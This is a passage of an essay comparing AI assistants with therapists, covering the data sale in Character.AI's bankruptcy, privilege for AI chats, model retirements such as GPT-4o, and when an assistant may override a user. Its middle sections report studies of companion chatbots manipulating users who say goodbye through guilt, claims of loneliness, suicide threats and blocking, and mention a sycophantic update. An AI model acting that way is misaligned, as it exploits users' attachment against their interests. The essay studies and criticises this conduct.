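Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for assets including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

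Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service. That is a fair distinction. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a higher price leaves more money for creditors.

Leaving out minors' accounts improves on the first plan but may not protect everyone it should. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth date may look like an adult in the records. The states had also objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors, but the announcement doesn't mention users who have since turned 18. The buyer has said it is committed to high privacy standards, but that protects adults much less than a term in the court's order would.

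### What happens to a retiring therapist's files

Therapists also close their practices and sometimes sell them. Standard 6.02 of the psychologists' code requires psychologists to plan how their records will be transferred and kept confidential if they leave the practice. Many therapists name a colleague in a professional will, which gives the location of the files and explains how to contact clients if the therapist dies. HIPAA allows a clinic to transfer ordinary files when it sells the practice, provided the buyer is, or will become, a health organisation bound by the same law.

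The buyer of a therapy practice may therefore acquire clients' secrets but still has a duty to keep them confidential. Character.AI's contract did not specify whether that duty would continue. OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the company to transfer personal data in a sale or bankruptcy, so this case matters to users of general-purpose assistants.

An assistant's maker could prepare as a therapist does. While still solvent, it could promise that any buyer must keep the existing limits on use, and name an independent custodian to take the records if no buyer agrees. Users should be able to export or delete everything before a transfer, and Saubestre thinks the transfer should at least require them to opt in. The company could lock the accounts of people who don't reply and delete them after a year, which would protect people who had forgotten the app. Requiring consent would lower the sale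 price, since the buyer would get fewer accounts, but a therapist can't raise the price of a practice by offering clients' secrets to the highest bidder either.

### People who never agreed to be in the file

Daniel, the colleague whose affair came up during the dinner plans, never agreed to a privacy policy. Therapists' files also contain information about husbands, mothers and bosses who never consented to being included. We tolerate this because clients can't discuss their lives without mentioning other people, and because the therapist normally doesn't use the information outside therapy.

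Meta's Muse, as described earlier, keeps files on people its users mention, including people who have never used it. Suppose Daniel's wife and his colleague use the same assistant. The company then holds both the wife's questions about his late nights and the colleague's account of the affair. Even if the assistant never tells his wife, software that combined the two could start showing her ads for divorce lawyers. The company should never combine different users' memories about the same person, and should not build a profile of anyone who hasn't signed up.

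Giving Daniel a right to see what his colleague wrote would expose what she had confided. It would be better if he could ask the company to stop building a profile of him, and the company did not confirm whether anyone had mentioned him. His colleague could still discuss him in her own chats.

Sharing an account is more dangerous for the user. Standard 10.02 requires a psychologist who sees a couple to take reasonable steps at the outset to clarify who the client is and how the psychologist will use what each person reveals. An assistant on a family tablet usually hasn't clarified either point. If a woman uses it to plan how to leave a violent husband, he might find the plan by asking for a summary of recent chats, or see a notification about a women's refuge.

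Separate profiles with their own locks would prevent much of this. Notifications shouldn't show sensitive subjects, and the assistant should offer a temporary chat when a user says someone else can open the account. It shouldn't guess who is typing from their writing style, since a wrong guess could reveal what the user confided.

### Should conversations with an AI have a privilege?

The best argument for an AI privilege follows Stevens's reasoning in *Jaffee*. Some people confide in an assistant because they can't afford a therapist or fear the stigma of seeing one. A driver who tells an assistant about his guilt may hear his words read out at trial, though they would have stayed private if he had been able to afford a psychologist. If that risk keeps him silent, the court gains no evidence and he gets no help.

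But many people already confide in assistants, even though no legal privilege protects their chats. They may not realise that a court can obtain those chats, or they may be willing to confide regardless. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of consenting users about subpoenas and comparing what the two groups disclose over the next few months. If the warning makes little difference, the argument that people need a privilege to speak candidly is weak, although the unfairness to the poorer driver remains.

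A privilege for assistant chats could also keep much more evidence out of court than the privilege for therapy does. People use assistants for their accounts, contracts and travel, so a privilege covering every chat would hide ordinary records of fraud, as well as searches for ways to dispose of a body. Limiting it to emotional support would bring back the uncertainty that the court rejected in *Jaffee*, because a user may mention suicidal thoughts while getting help with a tax return.

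A company might also use the privilege to protect itself. At least seven families sued Character.AI over suicides or other harm to users' mental health, according to Smalley. In such a case, the chats may be the main evidence of what the product did, and a company that could invoke the privilege could withhold them from the people it had allegedly harmed. The privilege should therefore belong to the user or the user's estate, and the company should not be able to claim it for its own benefit.

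A workable privilege would cover a separate confidential mode that the user deliberately opens. The company would qualify only if it kept those conversations out of training, advertising and any sale of the business, and explained the exception for serious threats on the opening screen. The user would then know what the law protects before typing anything. A user who reveals a secret in an ordinary chat would still have no privilege, so the assistant should offer to switch modes as soon as the conversation turns personal.

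## How should the relationship end?

A therapist is supposed to work towards no longer being needed. Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. They must first discuss the ending with the client and suggest other therapists where appropriate, unless the client's or an insurer's actions prevent this.

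Some endings have nothing to do with the client's progress, as when a clinic closes or a psychologist's contract runs out. Standard 10.09 requires psychologists, when they take a job or contract, to make reasonable efforts to arrange for clients' care in case it ends, with the clients' welfare coming first. The American Counseling Association's code also forbids abandonment, which it defines as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending that puts the client at risk. A therapist who stops returning a suicidal client's calls has abandoned that client, but one who spends two months introducing clients to a colleague before moving to another city has not.

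In the last sessions, client and therapist usually go over what has changed, plan how the client will manage alone, and talk about the loss. Kelly and colleagues cite a qualitative study in which clients who had agreed to stop felt prepared and found the ending natural, while forced endings left clients disappointed and worried. Agreement may make endings easier, but the study doesn't prove it, because clients who have recovered are more likely to agree to stop and would probably feel better about stopping anyway.

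The company behind an assistant can end the relationship without asking the user, much as a clinic can by closing. It can also change the assistant's personality overnight and leave everything else in place, which no clinic can do with a therapist.

### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) recounts that people who had talked to the same companion for months or years then found it "cold" and "distant". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a study in which users treated the change as their companion's death. The restriction took something away from users who had wanted sexual advances, but it also protected those who never had, and the sharp fall in harassment complaints described earlier came after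 it.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February.

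Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made over nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work and other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye to their assistant, Hugh. Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with milder complaints about choice or none. Only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, so this difference is suggestive at most.

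Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which an AI model sorted into categories. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of the relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or answer quality. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history. One likely explanation is that ChatGPT keeps its memories outside the model, so GPT-5 could read the same notes, much as a new therapist can read a client's old case file.

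Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users were upset, because both cover only people who posted under a protest hashtag. Wu's categories are also provisional, since only one person has rechecked a sample of them.

Many protesters complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes this and points to research on attachment that would explain the protest as grief, not a rational judgement about lost abilities. But someone can miss a particular voice even if its successor is just as empathetic, as a client may miss a retired therapist while finding the replacement equally kind.

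### Planned or not, announced or not

Kelly and colleagues use the term "AI discontinuation effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that can follow when AI mental health support suddenly ends or gets worse. They sort such endings by whether the company planned them and whether it gave users time to prepare. OpenAI planned its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, but the removal came as a shock to users. It planned the model's retirement in February too, and announced it in advance. A company can also warn users of an unplanned ending, such as when a security breach forces it to close a service within a few days. The worst case is an insolvent company that switches off its servers without telling anyone. Character.AI's adult users will probably avoid that if its buyer keeps the service running as planned.

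Any of these can happen without the service closing. Kelly and colleagues call the result "zombie AI", a system that people can still open but whose personality or responsiveness has changed greatly. By this standard, a silent update can be an ending, and a company that announces only closures will miss many of the losses its users feel.

The framework is a proposal with no new data. GPT-4o's history doesn't settle whether notice helps, either. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, although users had two weeks' warning. But a warning also gives people time to organise a protest, so the number of posts is a poor measure of distress. A company could find out more by randomly giving consenting users two weeks' or three months' notice and asking both groups how they were doing afterwards.

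### Is it wrong to invite a bond that the company can rewrite?

Lange thinks the problem begins long before any update and would not be satisfied by notice alone. On this view, friendship assumes that each person's conduct is their own, and that no outsider can rewrite it or replace one of the friends while the friendship continues. An AI companion meets none of these conditions, because the company decides how it behaves and can change or replace it. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano gives Christian the words that win Roxane's love, so she can't hold Christian to account for them. Likewise, a Replika user who asks the companion why it has turned cold is asking something that had no part in the decision.

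Lange then turns to reliance. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust is responsible to that client even if nobody formally promised anything. If the adviser was following a firm's script, the firm has obligations to the client too. Lange concludes that it is wrong to design a product that invites people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship while the company keeps the power to revise it unilaterally. The wrong is *pro tanto*: it counts seriously against the design, but other reasons can outweigh it. It doesn't depend on whether the AI has feelings or whether the company ever makes a harmful change.

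Lange argues that the design produces the expectations even when users know they are talking to a company's product, and that terms of service can't cancel what a warm and attentive manner suggests every evening. The argument is convincing about terms of service but less convincing about plain statements to users. Clients become attached to therapists they know they will leave, and nobody thinks the therapists wrong them by being kind. Kelly and colleagues also note that fewer people drop out of therapies with a fixed length than out of open-ended ones. If an assistant never promised to stay, and reminded users every few months that the model would eventually change, much of the false expectation would disappear. Lange would still object that users can't hold the company to account within the conversation.

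The power to revise an assistant also protects its users. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to withdraw, within days, an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Lange objects to inviting the bond, not to every use of this power. The objection would not apply to a companion that ran on the user's own computer, under the user's control. But that companion would be no more of an independent friend than Replika is, and its user could rewrite it after every quarrel. The argument therefore seems strongest without a theory of friendship, as an argument about a company's power over something people have come to rely on. Such power is also why fiduciaries have duties.

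Lange applies a weaker version to general-purpose assistants. A company that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion should either design against this or accept the duties that come with it, which include giving notice of changes to the assistant's personality, letting users opt out for a time, and letting them take their history elsewhere. Among the protesters' posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

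### When the user says goodbye

A client can leave therapy at any time. A therapist who thinks the client is leaving too soon may say so and explain why, but has to accept the client's decision.

Many companion apps make leaving harder. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) had a GPT model play the user in short conversations with six apps. After four replies, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types by hand. More than a third of all the responses were manipulative. Some of these hinted that the user was about to miss something or implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question or carried on as though nobody had said goodbye.

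The tactics work, at least briefly. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that users stayed longer and wrote more, with engagement after the goodbye rising up to 14-fold. People normally write very little after saying goodbye, so a 14-fold increase could mean an average of three and a half messages per person after a manipulative farewell, compared with a quarter of a message after an ordinary one. In the test of the six apps, a model played the users, so the results show how readily the apps use these tactics, not how often real users encounter them.

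For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman tried to break up with a Character.AI character that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself, which left her afraid to try an AI relationship again. Another decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged in years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. A third woman's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

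These problems also arise outside companion apps. Several participants had relationships with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. When one ChatGPT user complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, which is the outcome a therapist would hope for.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship. Their study can't show that the companies intended this. Another user had created the suicidal character, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, and language models can also pick up jealous lines from fiction. The study also had few participants, who chose which excerpts to share. But even if a company didn't plan a character's suicide threat, it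 is responsible for preventing more of them.

Chen and Hiniker recommend letting users go. For an assistant, this means answering a goodbye with a goodbye, without a follow-up question or a claim to be lonely. In a month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that people can be sad about parting even without manipulation. If someone asks to delete their account, the company can point out once that they may want to download their data, then delete the account. The assistant should try to keep someone from leaving only when "goodbye" might mean suicide, in which case it should ask about that directly.

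### When nobody ends it

Many people will neither leave their assistant nor lose it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts this lack of a natural ending as a possible harm. Human relationships end when people move away, fall out or die, but software can go on indefinitely, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to stop it. The paper quotes a Replika user who wondered what would become of the companion if the two could never talk again, and then avoided the app for a day. Other users have felt guilty about leaving their companions idle.

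Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could become more independent over time, or that its story could reach a conclusion. Their example is Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected pets died, but some pets that were well looked after grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that these ideas are speculative, and they would be a poor fit for a general-purpose assistant. An assistant shouldn't claim to want to retire, just as it shouldn't claim to be lonely, and its user would still need help with tasks such as next year's tax return.

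Therapy can work towards an ending because it has a goal. An assistant may be helping with dozens of goals, but some of those end. For example, a woman who wants support through a divorce could agree with the assistant to talk about it every Sunday until the hearing in June. After the hearing, the assistant could ask whether she wants to stop, and offer to delete its notes about her husband. This would give the Sunday talks a proper ending, though the assistant would still manage her calendar.

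Regular reviews could address some of what remains. Twice a year, the assistant could ask the questions that Standard 10.10 requires a psychologist to consider. Are these conversations still helping? Is any of this making things worse? Is there something you would now rather do without me? Kelly and colleagues recommend that AI therapy start with plenty of structure and gradually hand over responsibility. A user could choose this for a task like writing difficult emails, with the assistant writing full drafts at first and later only commenting briefly on the user's own.

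But a psychologist who suggests stopping is following a professional duty, while a company that suggests it is giving up revenue. The company would be tempted to use the review to advertise everything the assistant has done. It should give "use it less" the same prominence as "carry on", and judge the review by whether users found it honest, not by how many stayed. A dependent user may also sincerely answer that all is well. A review can therefore let users take stock as they would at an ending, but they need a break, like the week off suggested earlier, to find out how they manage alone.

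### When the listener may walk out

Therapists don't always have to prepare a client for the end of therapy. Standard 10.10 also lets psychologists stop when a client, or someone connected with the client, threatens or endangers them. In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a partly similar rule that bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Business Standard. The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research.

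A threatened therapist can be hurt or followed home. An assistant can't be followed home, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. But the user may have more to lose than a client, because closing an account can take away years of notes as well as the assistant. Kelly and colleagues add that hostility towards a chatbot may be a sign of distress that a clinician should look into. A company that enforces such a rule could first end the conversation and give a warning. If it still has to close the account, it should let the person download their data and tell them where else to find help. These steps would take little effort, whether or not the model can suffer.

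### Retiring a model after three years

Suppose the widower who began with probate forms has used the same model for three years, and the company wants to retire it on 1 September. The model's notes cover his wife's illness, his medication, his choir and a quarrel with his son. Nobody has tested how much notice people need in this situation, so the timetable below is based on judgement.

On 1 March, the company tells him by email and in the app. It gives the date and the reason, explains that his memories will stay, and admits that the next model will sound different. The message comes from the company rather than the assistant because the company made the decision, and it contains no sales pitch. The company sends reminders in June and August.

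From the same day, he can download his notes with their dates, his full transcripts and any instructions he has written about how the assistant should talk. Many people with AI companions already keep such records by hand. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 43 of them and interviewed 13, found that some stored memories in Google Docs and used such material to rebuild a companion on another company's model. The rebuilt companion didn't always sound the same. Interviewees described Claude, for example, as nice but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o. One of the protesters in Lai's study thought the move was impossible and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

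Exporting the notes therefore protects his history and his freedom to switch assistants, but it doesn't preserve the voice he is used to. Knox and colleagues point out that the industry has no standards for moving such data. The file should at least be in plain text, which both he and another assistant can read. It should also come with a reminder that it contains his son's secrets as well as his own.

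From 1 May, the old and new models run side by side and share his memories. He can take his tax letters to the new one, keep his evening conversations with the old one, and change his mind. Some people end up preferring the successor. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey was glad that, with GPT-5, her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The new model shouldn't pretend to be the old one, and if he asks, it can explain that it is a different model reading the same notes. Running both costs the company money, but if one in a thousand of its 500 million users still wanted the old model, that would be 500,000 people.

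In August, the old model drafts a closing summary, which he can correct or decline. Kelly and colleagues suggest that such a summary cover progress, skills and a plan for coping. His might record that he has settled the estate, can cook four meals, rings his sister when he can't sleep and hasn't yet answered his son's letter. It should contain nothing about the model being sad to leave him. He can have a last conversation on 31 August if he wants one.

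For people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression or a recent crisis, Kelly and colleagues recommend a slower withdrawal, earlier referral to human services and, where possible, human oversight. To avoid searching private conversations to identify these people, the company could start by giving anyone who asks three more months with the assistant, without requiring a reason, and by offering every user a phone line with trained staff. If a user has let the assistant keep a note about a past overdose, the assistant can bring up its retirement early and ask who else they could talk to.

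The company can retire the model without deleting any memories. If the widower moves to the new model, he keeps the same controls and can remove any notes he doesn't want it to read. If he leaves, the company should give him time to check that his download works, then delete his notes, transcripts and backups within 30 days. If he never replies, it should lock the account and delete it after a year, as it would after a sale of the business.

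A dangerous fault might force the company to withdraw the model within a day. The user would then lose the overlap between the old and new models, and the last conversation. The company could still explain what had happened, let him download his data, and have the new model draft the closing summary from his notes.

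## When may an assistant act against a user's wishes for the user's own good?

A therapist who thinks a client is leaving therapy too soon has to let her go. If the same client says she plans to kill herself tonight, the therapist may call an ambulance even if she begs them not to. Both decisions concern her own life, so therapists need to explain why they must respect one and may override the other.

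### Respecting a choice and preventing harm

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, beneficence (the duty to help), avoiding harm, and justice. None automatically outranks the others, so clinicians have to weigh them in each case. Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists should both benefit people and respect their self-determination. The code also states that people may need special safeguards if their vulnerabilities "impair autonomous decision making".

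Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that people aren't making knowingly or freely. If the man has heard the warning and still wants to cross, stopping him is hard paternalism.

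Beauchamp and Childress allow hard paternalism only rarely. The person must face serious harm, the intervention must be likely to prevent it and do more good than damage, and there must be no less restrictive option. For example, a therapist who could persuade a client to give her pills to a neighbour should try that before calling an ambulance.

Informed consent prevents many of these conflicts. It means agreeing after learning what is proposed, its risks and the alternatives, and therapists seek it again as treatment changes. A client who learns in the first session that her therapist might phone her brother in a crisis can ask the therapist to phone her sister instead. An assistant's user has no such first session, so the assistant should discuss consent when the conversations become personal.

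### What helps when someone may be suicidal

Clinicians begin by asking directly about suicidal thoughts, plans, past attempts and access to pills or weapons. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked, though many people fear that the question will plant the idea.

The answers help a clinician plan care but don't reveal who will die. Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from five decades and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. A long-memory assistant may know about more of these factors than a hospital doctor does, but having more weak predictors doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

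The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed safety planning, in which client and clinician together write a short list of the client's warning signs, things to do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, professional contacts, and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared American veterans' emergency departments that offered this plan and follow-up calls with departments that gave usual care. Over six months, 3% of patients with a plan showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The departments were not randomly assigned, and the calls may explain part of the difference, but the plan takes away almost none of the client's freedom.

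Involuntary treatment takes away much more. A hospital can keep someone away from a gun during the worst few days, but the patient may also lose their job or their trust in doctors as a result. Ross and colleagues (2024) studied almost 200,000 visits by American veterans with suicidal thoughts or recent attempts. About 12% attempted suicide in the following year whether or not the hospital admitted them. Admission seemed to help those who had made an attempt within the past day. The researchers estimated that admission lowered the risk for 28% of all patients and raised it for 24%. These figures cover both voluntary and involuntary admissions.

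Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They compared similar people who happened to see doctors more or less inclined to commit patients. In cases where doctors might disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. This is weak evidence about people in obvious, immediate danger, whom almost any doctor would admit. But it is a good reason not to treat force as the safe choice whenever a clinician is unsure.

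### From a second opinion to an ambulance

An assistant can do several things a user doesn't want, from disagreeing with them to calling the police, though it can't detain anyone. It should need more evidence before taking a step that would do more harm if it were mistaken. Let *p* be the chance that a user is in danger, *B* the good a step does if they are, and *H* the harm it does if they aren't. On average, the step does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

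Suppose *B* is 100. If asking about suicide mildly offends someone who is fine, *H* might be 0.1, and the question is worth asking when the chance of danger is above one in a thousand. If a police visit does 20 units of harm to someone who is fine, the chance has to be above one in six. These numbers are invented. The formula also treats a competent adult's refusal as just another harm to weigh, which is incompatible with respect for autonomy. So a step has to pass this test, but passing isn't enough to justify it.

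The mildest step is to offer another view. If a user is about to resign in anger, the assistant can give one reason to wait until morning, and the user can still resign. If the assistant has misjudged them, they lose a minute to an unwanted lecture. It can reduce that risk by asking questions before it advises. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same scripted messages from people in distress. On average, therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots date from May 2024, and the scripted messages never changed in response to a question, so the study shows how the two groups responded but not which approach led to better results.

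Refusing to reassure a user again is more intrusive. Someone with severe health anxiety may feel better for an hour after hearing that a mole looks harmless, then ask again. Therapists often treat this by helping the client tolerate the doubt without more reassurance. In the same study, chatbots reassured people 1.6 times on average and therapists 0.2 times. An assistant with memory can tell that this is the fortieth question about the mole, and could point out that it answered on Tuesday. The worst error is to miss a change in the mole, because the user could die. The assistant should therefore check for new symptoms every time, and withhold reassurance only if the user agreed to this while calm.

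There is some experimental support for suggesting that a user take a break from AI or turn to a friend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they asked other people for help.

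Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have affected the loneliness they reported. The evidence for the first drop in loneliness is also modest (*p* = 0.03). More importantly, two weeks without any assistant is very different from a suggestion to take a walk. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), but the announcement doesn't report whether people take one or feel better. Such a suggestion can hurt a user who has no friends to call. Breaks also reduce use of the product, so the company has a reason to suggest them too rarely.

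ChatGPT can switch to a more cautious model in the middle of an emotional conversation, which takes a choice away from the user. The justification is that some models handle a crisis better than others. After an update in October 2025, the share of ChatGPT's test responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures measure how well the model followed OpenAI's own rules, not whether users were safer. If the switch is a mistake, a crime novelist may get helpline numbers, or someone in distress may lose the model they trusted. The assistant should at least tell the user about the switch.

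OpenAI also uses software to estimate users' ages and applies stricter settings to those it believes are 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teen version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, has tighter limits around self-harm and eating disorders and alerts parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. Paternalism is easier to justify for a 14-year-old than for an adult. But when the software gets a user's age wrong, it either makes an adult prove their age or leaves a teenager without the protection.

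Contacting someone the user has chosen is a bigger step, but the user can consent to it in advance. Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to name a trusted contact, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the case, which OpenAI aims to have them finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat.

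This follows clinical practice closely, though OpenAI's announcement includes no results. A false alarm may frighten the user's sister and reveal something the user wanted to keep private, and an hour may be too long in a real emergency. Some users may also hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid an alert. The user can remove the contact at any time, even in a crisis. It would help to let users choose a one-day delay on removal while they are well, so that a removal made in a crisis would not take effect immediately.

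Alerting emergency services without consent is the last step. It should require a clear statement that the user is about to attempt suicide or already has, and a trained person should decide after trying to get the user to accept help. Even then, the company may not know where the user is. The police may frighten or injure someone who was only quoting a song, but if the danger is real and the company does nothing, the user may die. Companies have a reason to call too often, because a death is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless police visit.

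The number of alarming conversations also matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's August 2025 policy was not to report self-harm cases to the police, but it later made an exception. It will contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager is in imminent danger and it can't reach the parents. Most of the 1.2 million people need a good reply, and perhaps a helpline, far more than a visit from the police.

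### What the companies' own rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should respect people's decisions about their own lives and also care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". It describes acceptable reliance as the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their other sources of support.

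Askell and colleagues also explain why they avoid a rule such as always recommending professional help with emotional topics. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about them. When there is a risk to life, however, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business using Claude has instructed.

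OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

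The two documents mostly agree, but a model could go wrong in different ways by following each. A model that relies on what a person would endorse might mistake its own opinion for theirs, while a model that never acts on a prediction might let someone continue a habit they would be glad to break. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is a user who is content with a habit that seems to be isolating them.

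Models may not follow written principles. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength, while support for users' own learning and skills scored lowest. The AI model that scored the conversations agreed with most experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. If the pattern holds with real users, current models are better at comforting people than at helping them manage without an assistant.

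### Which of a person's wishes should count?

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires from desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Knox and colleagues use a similar example to criticise products that serve only the immediate desire. A user who wants to chat until two in the morning may also wish they didn't want to. An assistant that serves what people endorse on reflection would help that user stop.

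Ratings that users give in the moment are a poor guide to whether an assistant is acting for their own good. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude was undermining people's own judgement. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Users who seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts gave lower ratings, and some expressed regret.

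Nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection, so the best evidence is usually what they have said about their own habits. If a user wrote in March, "I want to stop asking you before every decision," the assistant has good reason to remind them of this in April. But people change their minds, and a wish to have different desires can come from shame. For example, a quiet man who wishes he enjoyed parties may just need to stop apologising for staying at home.

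Other people argue that adults are entitled to choose an AI companion and that discouraging them is disrespectful. Someone who is housebound or has left a violent marriage may have thought hard about it and prefer the company of software. We don't send keen readers reminders to stop reading and phone a friend. This argument is strong when what the person wants in the moment is also what they want on reflection. In that case, an assistant that keeps hinting that they should seek human company is imposing its maker's idea of a good life on them.

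But a person's consent counts for less if the product has shaped what they want. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth affected how attached people became to it, and companies choose how warm their chatbots are. Knox and colleagues propose judging harm partly by comparison with a more responsibly designed companion. If someone would have kept seeing friends with a less possessive chatbot, and would have been better off, then the possessive one has harmed them even if they say they are happy.

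This is a good argument for changing the product, but a poor one for letting an assistant overrule its user. Friends, books and advertising shape our wishes too, and we still let people act on them. It would also be odd for a company to make an assistant hard to resist and then train it to scold users for giving in. According to *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, respecting autonomy includes giving users meaningful control over how intense the relationship becomes. A company can also remove some pressures without limiting what adults may choose. Elgan reports that the teen version of ChatGPT may not suggest that it has feelings for the user, and asks why adults don't get the same protection. The complaint is fair, since adults with that protection could still ask for a love story.

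### A lonely user asks the assistant to stop

Suppose a man moves to Leeds in December and works from home. In January he tells his assistant about seven calls or evenings with friends. By June that has fallen to one, and he is talking to the assistant most nights. It has suggested several times that he see people. In July he writes that he is sick of these suggestions and wants them to stop.

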